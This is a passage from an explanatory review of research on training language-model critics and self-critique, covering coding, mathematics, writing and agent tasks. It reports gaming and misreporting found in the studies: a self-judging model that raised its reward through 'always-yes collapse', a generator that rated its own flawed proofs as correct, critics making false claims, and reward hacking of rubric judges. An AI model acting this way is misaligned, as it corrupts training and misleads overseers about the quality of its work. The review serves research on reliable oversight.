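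Xie and colleagues first had the model write critiques with a hint based on the test results, such as the input, expected output and actual output of a failed test. They then trained it to write the same critiques without the hint. During reinforcement learning, the critic wrote eight critiques of each program, and the generator revised the program once for each critique. A critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

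The table shows the results of one revision on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The last two columns restate the published figures as shares of the programs that were initially wrong or right.

| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |
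| CTRL before reinforcement learning | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, shown the test results | 11.8% | 4.2% | 0% |

The fully trained critic repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o did, and did better overall because it made fewer correct programs incorrect. It matched an untrained critic that had access to test results, without running any tests itself. After five rounds, the generator solved 16.2 per cent of the problems with CTRL as critic, compared with 12.5 per cent with GPT-4o. On two easier sets of problems, one revision brought smaller gains of 2.7 and 1.0 points.

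One of the published critiques contains a false claim that the revision reward could fail to penalize. The task was to count the sections of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counted each group correctly but added the totals, so it counted some sections twice. The critique mentioned the overlap, but also wrongly claimed that the program didn't consider every section. It recommended checking each section in turn, which gives the right answer but is much slower. As long as the revised program finished in time, such a false claim would not lower the critic's reward in training.

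Advice that leads to slow programs may be a wider problem with this critic. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, 16.6 per cent of programs ran out of time after CTRL's critiques, compared with 10.5 per cent of first attempts and 8.9 per cent after GPT-4o's critiques.

### Training the verdict first

A critic that learns only from revisions may still judge poorly whether the original answer was correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Critique-RL* when they trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics problems. The generator had already learned to follow critiques and did not change during this training.

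They tried three rewards based on revisions:

- **Right revision:** 1 if the revised answer was right, otherwise 0.
- **Change in correctness:** the same reward, minus 1 if the first answer was already right.
- **Correction:** 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

Rewarding the critic when the generator's revised answer was correct made the critic too cautious. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it barely got better at correcting wrong answers. Rewarding the critic for the change in correctness had much the same effect, which makes sense because subtracting the original answer's correctness lowers the reward by the same amount for every critique of that answer.

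The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, which may be because it favours objecting even to answers that are probably right. If an objection is as likely to make the generator correct a wrong answer as to make it change a right answer to a wrong one, objecting raises the expected reward even when the answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. With each of the three rewards, the critic became better at recognising either right or wrong answers but worse at recognising the other.

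Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. Stage I ignores revisions and rewards only the verdict:

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the answer key, otherwise 0

Stage II adds the revision but keeps the verdict in the reward:

reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + *β* × (1 if the verdict is right)

A penalty limits how far the critic moves from its state at the end of Stage I. It is unclear how much the verdict counted, because Xi and colleagues give its weight, *β*, as 0.2 in their main description and 0.9 in an appendix.

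The table below gives the accuracy of the revised answers for a 7-billion-parameter generator and critic, with the accuracy of the critic's verdicts in brackets.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained only on example critiques | 51.8% (67.6%) | 78.8% (79.4%) | 59.5% (68.7%) |
| CTRL's single-stage reward | 53.9% (71.4%) | 81.4% (83.4%) | 65.0% (71.7%) |
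| Critique-RL, both stages | 58.4% (85.2%) | 87.7% (90.4%) | 65.8% (78.1%) |

Two-stage training clearly improved the verdicts on all three tests. It also greatly improved the revisions on MATH and GSM8K, but hardly improved them over the single-stage method on AQuA, a multiple-choice test.

Training in two stages explains only part of the gain. With the smaller models, the full method reached 48.6 per cent on MATH, compared with 46.1 for CTRL's method. Skipping Stage I but keeping the combined reward gave 47.6 per cent. Keeping Stage I but then dropping everything that protected the verdict gave 47.3. Some of the benefit of two stages may come from longer training, since each stage ran for 500 steps.

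Critique-RL uses no human-written critiques. A small Qwen model wrote the 6,000 starting examples, and the researchers kept critiques that led to correct revisions. That filter and both reinforcement-learning rewards require answer keys, but the trained critic can be used without them.

A developer with the same answer keys could instead train the generator directly. In Xi and colleagues' comparison on MATH, this raised the 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy to 49.8 per cent, or 52.4 per cent with a majority vote over three answers. One round of critique and revision, which also takes three model calls, reached 58.4 per cent.

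To check whether the critiques caused the repairs, Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect 600 critiques that had preceded a successful repair, with the right answers and worked solutions for reference. GPT-4o rated 93.3 per cent of them as high quality. It found that 3.8 per cent had misjudged the answer, which suggests that the generator made some repairs without the critic's help. The sample leaves out critiques that failed to help or led the generator to spoil a right answer, so the figures don't measure how reliable the critic is overall.

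### Critics for writing

Essays and research reports have no answer key or tests. Xi and colleagues tried Critique-RL on news summaries, using a reward model instead of an answer key. The average score rose from 19.7 to 20.8. But the same reward model trained the critic and graded the summaries, so the critic may only have learned that model's preferences.

Kim and colleagues designed a reward for such tasks called TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the first draft, the critique and the revision together. It gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

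- **Critique quality:** whether the critique is accurate about the draft, specific, important and actionable.
- **Uptake:** whether the revision follows the critique.
- **Targeted gain:** whether the revision improves what the critique set out to improve.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the critique and revision stay true to the original instruction.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which becomes the reward. Producing the diagnostic scores first gives the judge a basis for the final score, though it does not use a fixed formula. In the example of Mia's pens, the invented price should now earn a low score even if the generator gives the right change.

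The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the generator makes a separate revision from each. Training uses GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each critique's score and, here, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5, for example, become about +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Because each score is compared only with others for the same draft and generator, an easy task or a skilled generator cannot raise all four values. Each critique leads to only one revision, however, so luck in that revision can still affect the critique's score.

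In each of three rounds, Kim and colleagues update the critic and then the generator. The judge compares each revision with its first draft without seeing the critique. When it prefers the revision, the researchers pair the two texts for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator to make the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. The aim is for the generator to write the better version without a critique, as in the critique distillation that Jin and colleagues tested with weak critics.

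The results on WritingBench, which tests writing across many formats, include a check of the critiques before the generator was trained. Each figure in the last column is for a trained generator writing without a critic.

| Feedback | Revision by the original Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision or training | 72.33 | 72.33 |
| Told to improve the draft, no critique | 73.30 | – |
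| Critiques of other drafts | 72.88 | – |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| 8B critic, rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| TAISCORE with alternating training | – | 76.72 |

The generator gained about a point from revising without a critique, roughly a third of its gain with the TAISCORE critic. A critic rewarded only for better revisions would get credit for that point. Revising with critiques written for other drafts helped less than revising with no critique, so the rest of the gain depended on the critique's comments on the draft itself.

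The trained 8B critic also beat an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters on this test and on all five measures from two other benchmarks. Its advantage on WritingBench was 1.29 points for immediate revisions but only 0.55 after the generator was trained. The differences between the three trained critics were similarly small. Kim and colleagues repeated the writing and scoring three times with each trained generator but did not repeat the training, so another training run might change the ranking.

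Alternating training accounts for the last 0.76 points of the rise from 72.33 to 76.72. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to the critic adapting to the generator's changing weaknesses. But the generator also trained on fresh drafts in each of three rounds, whereas the other generators trained in one stage. Updating the generator three times with an unchanged critic would show how much the critic's adaptation contributed.

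Other evidence for training critics and generators together is mixed on this point. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) paired web-design critics and generators from different stages of training. Later critics improved the revisions of every generator, including earlier ones, which suggests that the critics improved in general as well as adapting to the generators they trained with. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), critics for web-shopping and simulated-science agents raised rewards more than a fresh attempt did, at early, middle and late stages of training.

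### Relying on model judges

TAISCORE needs no human labels during training, but it relies heavily on one model, gpt-oss-120B, which filtered the training prompts, scored the critiques and chose the revisions used to train the generator. If that model is biased toward a certain style, all these steps may reinforce the bias. The benchmarks used other evaluators, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but different models can share a bias.

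Kim and colleagues tested their judge, gpt-oss-120B, by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 critiques and revisions with the same instructions. For 89.5 per cent of prompts, the two judges had at least one top-rated critique in common. When both judges preferred one critique in a pair, they chose the same one 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. However, the critiques came from Qwen3-8B before any critic training, and agreement might fall once a critic has learned which critiques gpt-oss-120B scores highly.

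In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge produced about seven times as much exploitation as training with gpt-oss-120B. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120B, still made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement.

The best evidence that TAISCORE improved the writing is a blind comparison in which three students judged texts for 50 WritingBench prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained with the TAISCORE critic on 42 prompts and the original generator on three. They also preferred it to the generator trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques, by 35 to 7, and preferred alternating training to single-stage training, by 36 to 5. The remaining comparisons were ties or had no majority. The sample is small, and it covers only writing, so the research-report results still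 rest on model judges.

### Using a critic with another generator

A trained critic would save more work if developers could reuse it with new generators. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tested such reuse with agents that search for information over many steps. Their method, Caddie, pauses a Qwen3-4B agent at a random step, and a critic of the same size writes 16 pieces of advice. The agent continues from that step once with each piece, and the critic earns a reward each time the agent succeeds. Training requires the right answer to each question, or an environment that can detect success, but no labels for individual steps.

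On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, the critic raised the agent's success rate from 21.6 to 46.9 per cent when the agent could search a supplied set of passages. When Polezhaev and colleagues first trained the agent until it stopped improving, the critic still raised its success rate from 49.7 to 63.6 per cent.

The next table compares each trained critic with the same critic before reinforcement learning, for generators that were not used in the critics' training.

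| Method | New generator | Test | Alone | Critic before reinforcement learning | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| CTRL | GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Critique-RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | TheoremQA | 21.6% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Caddie | Kimi K3 | MuSiQue, supplied passages | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% |
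| Caddie | Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | 26.7% | 23.7% | 27.5% |

On CodeContests, CTRL's critic helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, which without critiques solved more than twice as many problems as Qwen2.5-Coder. Five rounds of CTRL's critiques raised GPT-4o's score to 25.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent after five rounds of self-critique. On LiveCodeBench, where the two generators scored within two points of each other without critiques, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, or from itself, than with CTRL's.

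Most of the apparent transfer to TheoremQA, a test of university-level mathematics and science, may be due to the generator. Before reinforcement learning, the critic judged only 24.4 per cent of the answers correctly, about what it would have scored by approving every answer, yet the generator's accuracy rose by 8 points after the critiques. Critique-RL more than doubled the accuracy of the critic's verdicts, to 51.1 per cent, but added only 0.6 points to the generator's final accuracy. The generator is a reasoning model, so it may have gained mainly from a second attempt.

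Caddie's gains on Kimi K3 are harder to explain this way, because untrained critics made that model worse. But the critic may have learned habits that suit MuSiQue, such as finishing within the test's short context limit. When agents searched Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages, two of the three new generators gained less than a point. Polezhaev and colleagues also tested MuSiQue-trained critics on other tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, success on simulated retail customer service rose from 50.3 to about 58 or 59 per cent, depending on the critic. On a web-search test, one critic raised success by a point and the other lowered it by 4.3 points.

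They also warn that on short tasks without tools, a critic rewarded for the final outcome may solve the task itself and tell the generator what to write. Such a critic might transfer well to weaker generators without teaching them anything about their errors, and could mislead a generator that knows more than the critic does.

To compare matched and mismatched critics for writing, Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same 8B critic, each with a different generator, then used each copy's critiques to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's WritingBench score to 75.96, while those trained with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it to 75.08 and 74.62. The untrained gpt-oss-120B raised it to 75.41, more than either mismatched critic. A developer who replaces the generator may therefore do better with a large untrained critic than with a small one trained with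 the old generator.

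## Experiments that train a model to critique itself

A separate critic has to run alongside the generator, and it may need retraining when the generator changes. A developer could avoid both problems by training one model to do both jobs, but sharing weights between the critic and the generator creates a risk. If training rewards the model for approving of its own work, it can get more reward by judging that work less strictly.

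### Learning to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed was the first clear success at intrinsic self-correction. Their method, SCoRe, has a model solve a problem, then tells it that the solution might contain an error and asks for a rewrite. The model writes no separate critique, so the experiment measures only whether the second answer is better. Training requires a program that checks answers against a key, but the finished model works without that program.

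In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, then wrongly claimed that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. In its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its own remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

Before turning to reinforcement learning, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They collected pairs of attempts from Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems. One set contained only pairs in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another matched wrong answers with right answers from separate attempts. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right. The last two columns below give the published figures as shares of the first answers that were wrong or right.

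| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| The model's own repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Own repairs, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Matched wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Matched answers, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

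Training the model on its own repairs made it change even more right answers to wrong ones, probably because every example began with a wrong answer. Adding right answers to the matched set stopped revision from changing any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, so as training went on, the model got better at fixing those mistakes and worse at fixing its new ones. The second is a collapse in behaviour, where the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then barely edits it. This also happens in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*, Kumar told VentureBeat that the model learned to ignore the instruction to correct itself and gave its best answer straight away.

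SCoRe trains on answers that the model writes during training, so the model learns to correct mistakes it currently makes. The first stage rewards the second answer and keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can earn more reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improving from the first to the second, so repeating the first answer earns no bonus. Xi and colleagues got little from a similar reward for their separate critic because the critic had no influence on the first answer, whereas in SCoRe one model writes both answers.

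After this training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2. Kumar and colleagues report the difference as a 15.6-point improvement. The trained model corrected wrong answers on 5.8 per cent of all problems, up from 4.6, and spoiled right answers on 1.4 per cent, down from 15.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning when to leave an answer alone. The accuracy of the model's first answers also rose, to about 60 per cent, which added more to the final score than revision did.

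Kumar and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed number of samples. After training, using some of the samples for successive revisions was more effective than using all of them for independent attempts. Many studies of prompted self-critique never made this comparison.

Because SCoRe checks only final answers, it can reward faulty reasoning. In another published example, the model first claims that a function takes infinitely many values, then corrects this to three. Before reaching this correct answer, it states that the values are the integers up to 1, which would also be infinitely many, but the answer checker would still give the solution full marks.

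### Scoring the critique as well as the verdict

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge the reasoning too. The model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

Shao and colleagues began with a critic, which they call the verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. To train the verifier, they collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. They do not say how many proofs the experts scored, so it is hard to estimate how much human labour the method needs.

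The verifier's reward was highest when its score matched the expert's:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns a reward of 0.5. Like other critics rewarded only for their verdicts, the verifier could give a faulty proof the correct score, cite a flaw that isn't there, and still earn the full reward.

To prevent this, experts also rated a set of the verifier's critiques on whether the reported flaws existed and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A correct score supported only by an invented flaw should then earn little or no reward.

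On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings had also been part of the verifier's reward, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier accepts. New ratings by experts would be better evidence that the verifier invents fewer flaws.

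### A generator that passed its own flawed proofs

Shao and colleagues then trained a generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could still improve a proof when given the flaws the verifier had found.

The paper gives no figures for this, and the comparison changes several things at once. The verifier had been trained as a critic, and it read a finished proof that it had not just written. The generator's training had rewarded only the proof, so it did not penalize false claims of correctness. The generator is less likely to have been unable to judge proofs, because it started each round of training from the verifier's weights. It may have lost some of that ability while learning to write proofs, or it may have had no reason to use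 it.

The remedy was to pay the generator for an honest assessment. After each proof it writes a critique of its own work and gives a score, using the same criteria as the verifier. The reward is:

reward = 0.76 × *proof score* + 0.24 × *accuracy of the self-score* × *quality of the self-critique*

The verifier scores the proof, and meta-verification provides the quality rating. Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the score the generator gave itself. A response in the wrong format receives no reward. The table shows the rewards for different responses if the meta-verifier gives full marks wherever it can.

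| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | For the proof | For the self-critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.50 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

A failed proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. The reward gives more weight to the proof than to the self-critique, so writing hopeless proofs on purpose and describing their flaws accurately is a poor strategy. It earns only 0.24 each time, far less than a correct proof that the generator misjudged.

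The reward does not make the generator especially cautious. Suppose a finished proof is correct with probability *p* and otherwise fatally flawed. The self-critique's expected reward is 0.24*p* if it claims success and at most 0.24(1 − *p*) if it admits failure. Claiming success therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above one half, and perhaps below it, since an admission of failure also has to identify a real flaw. A user might want a much higher probability of correctness before relying on the claim.

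All of these rewards depend on the verifier. If a proof has a flaw that neither the verifier nor the generator detects, the generator receives the full reward for the proof and for its mistaken confidence in it.

### Replacing the annotators

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier write several critiques of each proof to help the experts. They then automated the labelling:

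1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the model produces several meta-verifications. The critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw holds up, it receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

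In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts but do not give a rate.

Repeating the critique works well for flaws that the verifier finds only some of the time. If it finds a flaw in one critique out of five, at least one of 16 independent critiques will find it 97 per cent of the time. Repetition cannot help if the verifier never finds a proof's flaws. The process labels the proof as perfect, and the next verifier trains on that label. Having experts occasionally check a sample of proofs from scratch would guard against this, particularly if the sample included proofs that had passed every automatic check.

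The final rounds saved human labour because they needed no new labels, but they still depended on two sets of expert scores, one for proofs and one for critiques.

### What the proof-writing model achieved

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used the final model as both generator and critic in a search. The model first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, for a total of 4,096 critiques before the first revision. In each later round, the search kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight critiques, and the model wrote a revision for every pair. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks.

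The evidence varies in strength, mainly because of who graded the proofs.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate contest) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Mathematical experts |
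| 91 in-house contest problems | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist | Proofs improved over up to eight successive attempts | DeepSeek's verifier |

The verifier's grades are weak evidence, because the generator had been trained to score well with that verifier and the rival models had not. The experts' grades avoid this problem and show that the system wrote very good proofs, but not how much self-critique contributed, since Shao and colleagues did not run the same search with a separate critic or with no critic.

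The self-critique seems to have been fairly reliable. The model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it solved in full, and on the others it typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. These results apply to fresh-context review, because the model judged finished proofs in this search. On the shortlist problems, the generator assessed each proof in the same response in which it wrote the proof. The proofs it scored highest were also much better than average there, but only according to the verifier's grades.

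### Better programs without better self-review

Learning to critique can make a model better at generating answers even if it never critiques its own. For *Critique-Coder* (2025), Ruan, Jiang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to write programs, with rewards based on tests. For part of the training data, the models had to judge a program instead of writing one. They saw a problem and a program written by another Qwen model, wrote a critique and ended with a verdict of true or false. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the program's test results and 0 otherwise.

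The scores below are averages over five coding measures.

| Share of critique tasks in training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| 0% | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 51.5 |
| 50% | 46.2 | – |
| 100% | 44.5 | – |

When one in five training tasks was a critique task, both models did better than when they trained only on writing programs. LiveCodeBench, one of the five measures, was also used to choose which version of each model to keep. Without it, the advantage over training only on writing programs is still about 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. The smaller model also improved more on four kinds of logic problem, scoring 52.8 compared with 48.8 after training only on writing programs. Training on critique tasks alone left the smaller model slightly worse at coding than before training.

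Ruan and colleagues then tested whether the smaller model could choose among its own finished programs. For each LiveCodeBench problem, the model wrote ten programs and 64 critiques of each, and the researchers picked the program with the most favourable verdicts. The chosen programs were no better than the model's usual ones.

Their explanation is that a model cannot judge a finished answer without the reasoning behind it. This is doubtful, because the critique tasks in training also showed only the problem and the program, and the model still learned from them.

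The way they labelled the training programs may be part of the cause. They counted a program as correct if it passed at least 80 per cent of its tests, because some tests ran so slowly that correct programs could time out. They had also removed tests with long inputs, which often expose slow programs. The model may therefore have learned to approve programs that work on most small cases, whereas LiveCodeBench requires a program to pass every test. Another possible cause is that the model trained on a different model's errors, which it may recognise more easily than its own.

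Ruan and colleagues did raise the smaller model's LiveCodeBench score, from 59.0 to 62.0, by making it reason for longer before it answered. They conclude that critique training improves how a model checks its work while it is still solving a problem. That would fit both results, but they did not measure how many errors the model caught in its reasoning.

### When a model's verdict becomes its own reward

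DeepSeek's generator could not make the verifier more lenient, because the verifier was a separate copy whose weights stayed fixed while the generator trained. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere tested what happens without that protection in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and used the same model, as it changed, to judge the results.

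Another model, DeepSeek-R1, first turned each prompt into a checklist. A prompt might ask for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". The judge answered yes or no for each item, and a response that met more requirements earned a higher reward. The researchers measured progress on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, so the evaluation needed no human labels.

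Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse". Because the same weights generated and judged the responses, training raised the reward by making the judge output "yes" more often, which made the responses worse.

The training included several safeguards. The model also trained as a judge on labelled examples, so that its standard for judging whether a requirement was satisfied did not come only from its own output. It trained as a judge on its own recent responses too, but only on items where its repeated judgements mostly agreed. A penalty discouraged yes votes on responses that had failed overall, and the system took several votes on each item.

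| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, labelled examples and penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same, plus recent responses | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight votes instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |
| An unchanging copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B, a separate model | 200 | 82.4% |
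| gpt-oss-120B, a separate model | 200 | 84.0% |
| A program that checks the rules exactly | 200 | 87.2% |

With all the safeguards in place, self-judgement added about 3 points, or about 17 of the 541 prompts. Separate judges added 8 to 10 points. The runs differ in length, so longer training may explain part of that gap. The best self-judged run also used labelled examples, so it had some outside supervision.

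The unchanging copy is the most informative comparison. It could not become more lenient during training, yet the model learned nothing useful from it. Freezing the judge removes one way to cheat, but the generator still cannot learn from a judge that cannot tell good responses from bad ones.

### Good enough to detect, too noisy to train

Even a judge that makes few errors may be a poor source of reward. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied agents that must follow rules while pursuing a goal, such as checking a precondition before acting. A simple program can detect many violations. They compared such a program with a self-critic, the same model as the agent. Each supplied a penalty for every violation it reported.

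| Source of the penalty | Precision | Recall | Violations per episode after training | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-checking program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Self-critic that changes with the agent | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Frozen self-critic | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |

The self-critic found every violation that the program did, but agents trained with its penalties kept breaking the rules and never completed the task. The frozen self-critic failed in the same way, so changes in the critic during training were not the cause. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the critic's false alarms, which they put at about 6 per cent. That figure matches the precision, so it appears to be the share of reported violations that were false. The share of harmless actions that the critic flagged could be quite different.

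False alarms could also matter more as the agent improves. Suppose an agent commits 94 real violations and the critic raises 6 false alarms. If the agent then learns to avoid nine-tenths of its violations but the number of false alarms stays the same, about 39 per cent of the penalties will be for harmless actions.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it only limited support. The experiment used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with three runs per condition. Li and Shi write that the program worked in every run, but the averages and spreads they report suggest otherwise. The success figure is consistent with one run that always succeeded and two that never did. The violation figure implies that at least one run ended with roughly one violation per episode, about as many as with the self-critic. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding 6 per cent false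 alarms to the program's reports and checking whether training then failed. Li and Shi also disclose that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which makes an independent replication more valuable.

On other tasks, the self-critic could spot violations that were obvious from a single action, but it almost never noticed when an agent overwrote a file without reading it first, even when it was given the rules. Larger critics did no better at this.

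On simulated airline customer service, where success depends on what the customer wants, the self-critic predicted failures much better than written rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 compared with 0.23. But when Li and Shi used its verdicts as the reward, the agent's success fell to zero, while an agent rewarded only for the final outcome improved from 0.09 to 0.50. A developer could reasonably use such a critic to flag conversations for a person to read, but not to train the agent.

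### Comparing instead of approving

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had more success using a model as its own judge. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction and used a frozen copy of the starting model to compare its stories in pairs. Each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won against other stories for the same prompt.

This design blocks always-yes collapse in two ways. First, the judge's weights do not change. Second, every comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, and a judge cannot raise it by becoming more lenient.

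The judge compared stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion, gave it half the weight, and divided the other half among the earlier ones. They wanted to change the scoring before the model could learn to exploit it.

Human readers preferred the trained model to the original 70.5 per cent of the time. On FictionBench, a writing test judged by GPT-5.2, it beat the original in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, while a version trained with scores on a fixed set of criteria won 57.5 per cent. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps. The training used no human ratings and no stronger model, but it needed a list of criteria for good writing.

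The frozen judge worked here, whereas Cohere's model learned nothing about following instructions from a frozen copy of itself. The two experiments differ in model, task and form of judgement, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Motwani and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B could already pick out better stories from its own output before training, and the larger Qwen3-8B was better at it. Cohere's model may have lacked a similar ability to tell whether a response met precise requirements.

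Motwani and colleagues' judge only chose between stories, so their result supports training on a model's preferences but does not test its written critiques. Pairwise comparison also ranks two stories without measuring either against an absolute standard. A judge that checks whether an agent has just broken a rule, or whether a proof is missing a step, must be able to find the fault without a better example to compare it with.

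## Tests under adversarial prompts and reward exploitation

A critic's error rate on ordinary outputs can be a poor predictor of its error rate when training or a determined user selects for its mistakes. A user can do this by rewording a request until a harmful answer gets past the critic.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known early use of self-critique against harmful requests is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model trained on human ratings to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then had it criticise and revise each answer four times. For each round they drew one of 16 written principles at random. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy, and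 finally advises against the hacking.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers, so that it would give the safer reply straight away. This required human ratings of helpfulness, the written principles, some example critiques and 42,496 provocative prompts written by people, but no human labels of harm. A model wrote another 140,335 prompts.

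Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation. The model trained on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels of harm, and less helpful than either. Constitutional AI did better than training on human labels only after a second stage, in which a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers and a reward model was trained on those choices. The method's best-known result is therefore better evidence that model comparisons work than that written critiques do.

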